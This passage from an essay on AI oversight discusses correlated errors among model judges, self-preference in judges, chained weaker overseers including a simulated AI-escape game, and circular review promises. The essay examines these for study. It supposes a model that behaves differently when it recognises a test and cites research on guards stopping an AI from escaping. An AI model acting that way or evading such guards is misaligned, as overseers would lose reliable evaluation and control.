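| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to panels, since an evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which model is best. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to validate product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed each of its members, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helps somewhat.

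More accurate models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Some of this agreement may not be error, since two accurate models will also agree when the answer key is wrong.

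Two other results are weaker evidence of correlated errors than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But forecasters who are equally unsure make the same error whatever the outcome, and the human figures come from different questions. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), five copies of a small model voting together were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one copy. That model was wrong more than half the time, so independent votes wouldn't have helped either.

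In *JuryProbe*, the closest match to Anna and Ben, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to accept or reject short factual claims. They made some claims false by changing a number or a name, and focused on those that a stronger model could recognise as false. All three judges accepted the same 15.9% of the claims with a changed number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3.1% of the claims with a changed name, about 18 times the expected rate. A company that calls in a person only when the judges disagree would miss all of these false claims.

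When the judges also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim in these tests. Without references, the small judges unanimously accepted ten of 190 false scientific claims, and the larger judges unanimously accepted 21. A reference keeps the judges from relying only on one another because it is evidence from outside the panel, but it has to be relevant to the error. Judging everything against references raised the share of self-contradictory claims accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%.

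### Each version checked with help from the previous one

A developer who replaces an evaluator every few months may use the current version to check the next. Because the versions are ordered, induction can establish a guarantee for each one without circular reasoning. This requires a first version that somebody has verified by other means, and a step showing that if one version has the guarantee, the version it approves has it too.

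The theorem prover Milawa meets both requirements. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes its Level 1 as a proof checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of logic and is simple enough for mathematicians to establish its soundness by ordinary review. Levels 2 to 11 accept progressively larger steps, which makes proofs shorter and can make them faster to check. According to the project's page, *Milawa*, each later checker accepts only formulas that the first one accepts. The first checker verifies a proof that this holds for the second, the second verifies a proof that it holds for the third, and so on.

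The most powerful level finds these proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because an already trusted checker examines the result. The first version was also checked separately. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) give evidence that the whole prover is sound, from its 2,000-line core down to the machine code that runs it.

The induction is a theorem for Milawa but only an analogy for language models, because an old version's tests don't prove that the new version keeps the guarantee. If each check ensures only that the new version errs at most 1.5 times as often as the old one, an error rate of 1% could grow to 58% after ten replacements. Milawa avoids this by holding every level to the standard of Level 1. An evaluator's developer could do something similar by testing every version on the same kind of independently verified cases, in addition to having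 the previous version check it.

Shared errors make the step even harder. Suppose an old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a new version answers those 80 and ten more. On the remaining ten, the new version gives the old one's wrong answer six times, in line with the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured. If the old version grades by comparing answers with its own, it marks ten correct answers as wrong and six wrong answers as correct. It then scores the new version at 86% instead of 90% and misses most of the new version's mistakes.

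Kim and colleagues found that judges scored less accurate models too high, especially models from their own provider, and scored more accurate models too low. In Goel and colleagues' study, nine judges graded 39 models without access to the right answers, and models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges also favoured models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it descends from or one descended from it, or from another model in its family. Successive versions of one evaluator are often related in one of these ways.

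But a weaker supervisor doesn't always pass on its mistakes. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the supervisors' 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where supervisor and student had initially made different mistakes. This is encouraging for training, but an average gain in accuracy does not provide a guarantee that carries over from one version to the next.

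### Chains of weaker overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a chain of overseers might control models stronger than the first overseer. They had models play four games in which a guard tried to stop an opponent. The guard had to identify a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a deliberate flaw in a program, or prevent a simulated AI from escaping a company.

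They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In a chain, each model that a guard has successfully overseen becomes the guard for a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' success probabilities and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. For a target 400 points above the first guard in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

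| Game | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Each added step makes the individual steps easier but adds another chance of failure. Suppose the target is 500 points stronger in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game itself, and that skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability. The researchers' formula gives a single step a 15.1% chance of success. With two steps of 250 points, each succeeds 42.9% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 18.4% of the time. With three steps, the chain's success rate drops to 16.4%.

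Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they note that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink. The larger gap is in the induction, which assumes that a model becomes an honest guard once it has lost the game. Losing at Mafia doesn't make a model trustworthy, so the estimates leave out the step that Milawa's developers had to prove.

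### When everyone promises an eventual review

Suppose a tester reports that a model seems to behave differently when it recognises a test. The safety team promises to review the report eventually if the product team does, and the product team promises the same in return. If neither team ever reviews the report, neither has broken its promise on any day. The two promises therefore don't guarantee a review, just as circular reasoning couldn't establish "eventually 1" for the copying processes.

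A deadline turns each promise into a safety property. "The safety team reviews the report by noon on Friday" is true or false once noon arrives. But a shared deadline doesn't guarantee that either team delivers if each promise is still a plain conditional on the other. Both teams can miss the deadline at the same instant, and each can then excuse itself because the other didn't keep its promise.

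The circular reasoning is valid under the stronger form, in which a guarantee must hold one step longer than its assumption. Just before noon on Friday, neither team has missed a deadline, so both assumptions still hold and each team must have finished by noon whatever the other does. This follows directly from the definition, with the log of reviews as the run. A team that needs the other's findings before it can start therefore cannot honestly accept the contract.

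Different deadlines suit such teams better because they can make the promises an ordinary non-circular chain. The product team could promise a review by Wednesday without relying on anyone, and the safety team could promise one by Friday if the product team has met its deadline.

None of this proves that anyone will meet a deadline. A deadline can reveal a shortage of reviewers, but it doesn't supply more of them. If 40 reports arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 30, in the order they arrive, the queue grows by ten a day. After 15 days it holds 150 reports, or five days' work, and every later report misses a five-day deadline.

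A review can also be on time but worthless, since a reviewer may sign a minute before noon without reading the report. The contract permits any harm that happens before Friday. The company can prevent some of that harm with a program that blocks the release until a review is recorded. This program can enforce the safety property "no release without a recorded review", but the release will never happen if no one records a review.

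### Drafts exchanged in numbered rounds

Mutual reliance can also work well. In the drug review, a data reviewer and a statistician might improve each other's work over several rounds. The data reviewer guarantees that every figure in each draft table comes from a cited report, and the statistician guarantees the same for every correction in each draft list. Each relies on the other, because the data reviewer copies the statistician's corrections into the table and the statistician derives new corrections from the table.

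The evaluators publish both drafts of a round at the same time and never change them afterwards. The first table comes straight from the reports, and the first list of corrections is empty. In every later round, each evaluator uses only drafts from earlier rounds.

The first-violation argument justifies the circular reasoning here. Each person guarantees a sound draft as long as all earlier drafts are sound. The first draft with an invented figure would break its writer's guarantee, because that writer had seen only sound drafts. So if both people keep their guarantees, no draft will contain an invented figure.

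Working in rounds makes each guarantee hold at least one round longer than its assumption. If the statistician invents a correction in round 3, the table for round 3 must still be sound, because the data reviewer hasn't seen the correction yet. Only the table for round 4 may be unsound. If the two edited a shared document at the same time, each could rely on a sentence the other was still writing, and their reliance would again be circular, with no delay to break the loop.

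Unlike a vote, the argument also doesn't require independent errors. The earlier per-step error bound applies even if both writers share the same weaknesses, as long as each writer's error rate stays low after a long and persuasive exchange. The studies of correlated errors don't test whether error rates stay low after such an exchange, because their judges answered without seeing one another's drafts.

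The argument also doesn't show that the writers will reach an answer, since they could exchange sound drafts forever. A fixed final round ends the exchange but doesn't make the last draft complete. If the writers are language models and agree by then, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right, because models often settle on the same wrong answer without any exchange.

### Are beliefs steps in a run?

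A sceptic could object that the theorems don't apply to evaluators. Abadi and Lamport reason about variables that take definite values in a sequence of states. A reviewer's belief forms gradually, often from both evidence and habit, and the reviewer may never write it down. The facts don't change step by step either. A trial that assigned patients by the day of the week was unsound before anyone reviewed it, so "the trials are sound" didn't become false at any point during the review.

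This objection weakens the theory's reassurances but not its warnings. Maier points out that his proof of incompleteness needs no notion of computation, whereas proofs of soundness do. His counterexample to unrestricted circular reasoning doesn't need one either, so Anna's and Ben's approvals can fail to support each other even if beliefs are nothing like steps in a computation. The first-violation argument does need steps, and two reviewers don't meet that requirement merely by influencing each other's opinions over time.

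It can apply to what the reviewers put on record, under three conditions:

- **Ordered commitments.** Each evaluator enters answers in a log, nobody changes an entry later, and each answer relies only on earlier entries.
- **Recorded guarantees.** Before the work starts, the evaluators write down what an entry of each kind claims, in terms that they all understand in the same way.
- **A definite moment of violation.** Each entry either meets its guarantee when the evaluator records it or breaks it at that moment.

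The log is then a run, and each new entry is a step. The trial was always unsound, but the guarantee failed when the reviewer recorded the entry "this trial is sound". The failure has to happen at a definite moment, though nobody has to notice it at the time. An auditor might find the mistake a year later and still identify the first false entry.

Under these conditions, it is a theorem that all entries in the log are sound if every evaluator makes a sound entry whenever all earlier entries are sound. Whether people or models meet that requirement is an empirical question. A tester can estimate how often they fail by giving them logs that experts have verified and checking the next entry, though real logs may differ from those in the test.

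Many important judgements don't meet the third condition. "This model is reasonably safe" may never become definitely false, because reviewers disagree about what counts as reasonable. "This model will cause no serious incident next year" would become false at a definite moment, but that moment is when an incident happens, not when the evaluator makes the entry. Evaluators could instead record narrower claims, such as "the model passed these 200 tests on this date". The first-violation argument can protect those claims, but somebody still has to judge how much they show about next year.
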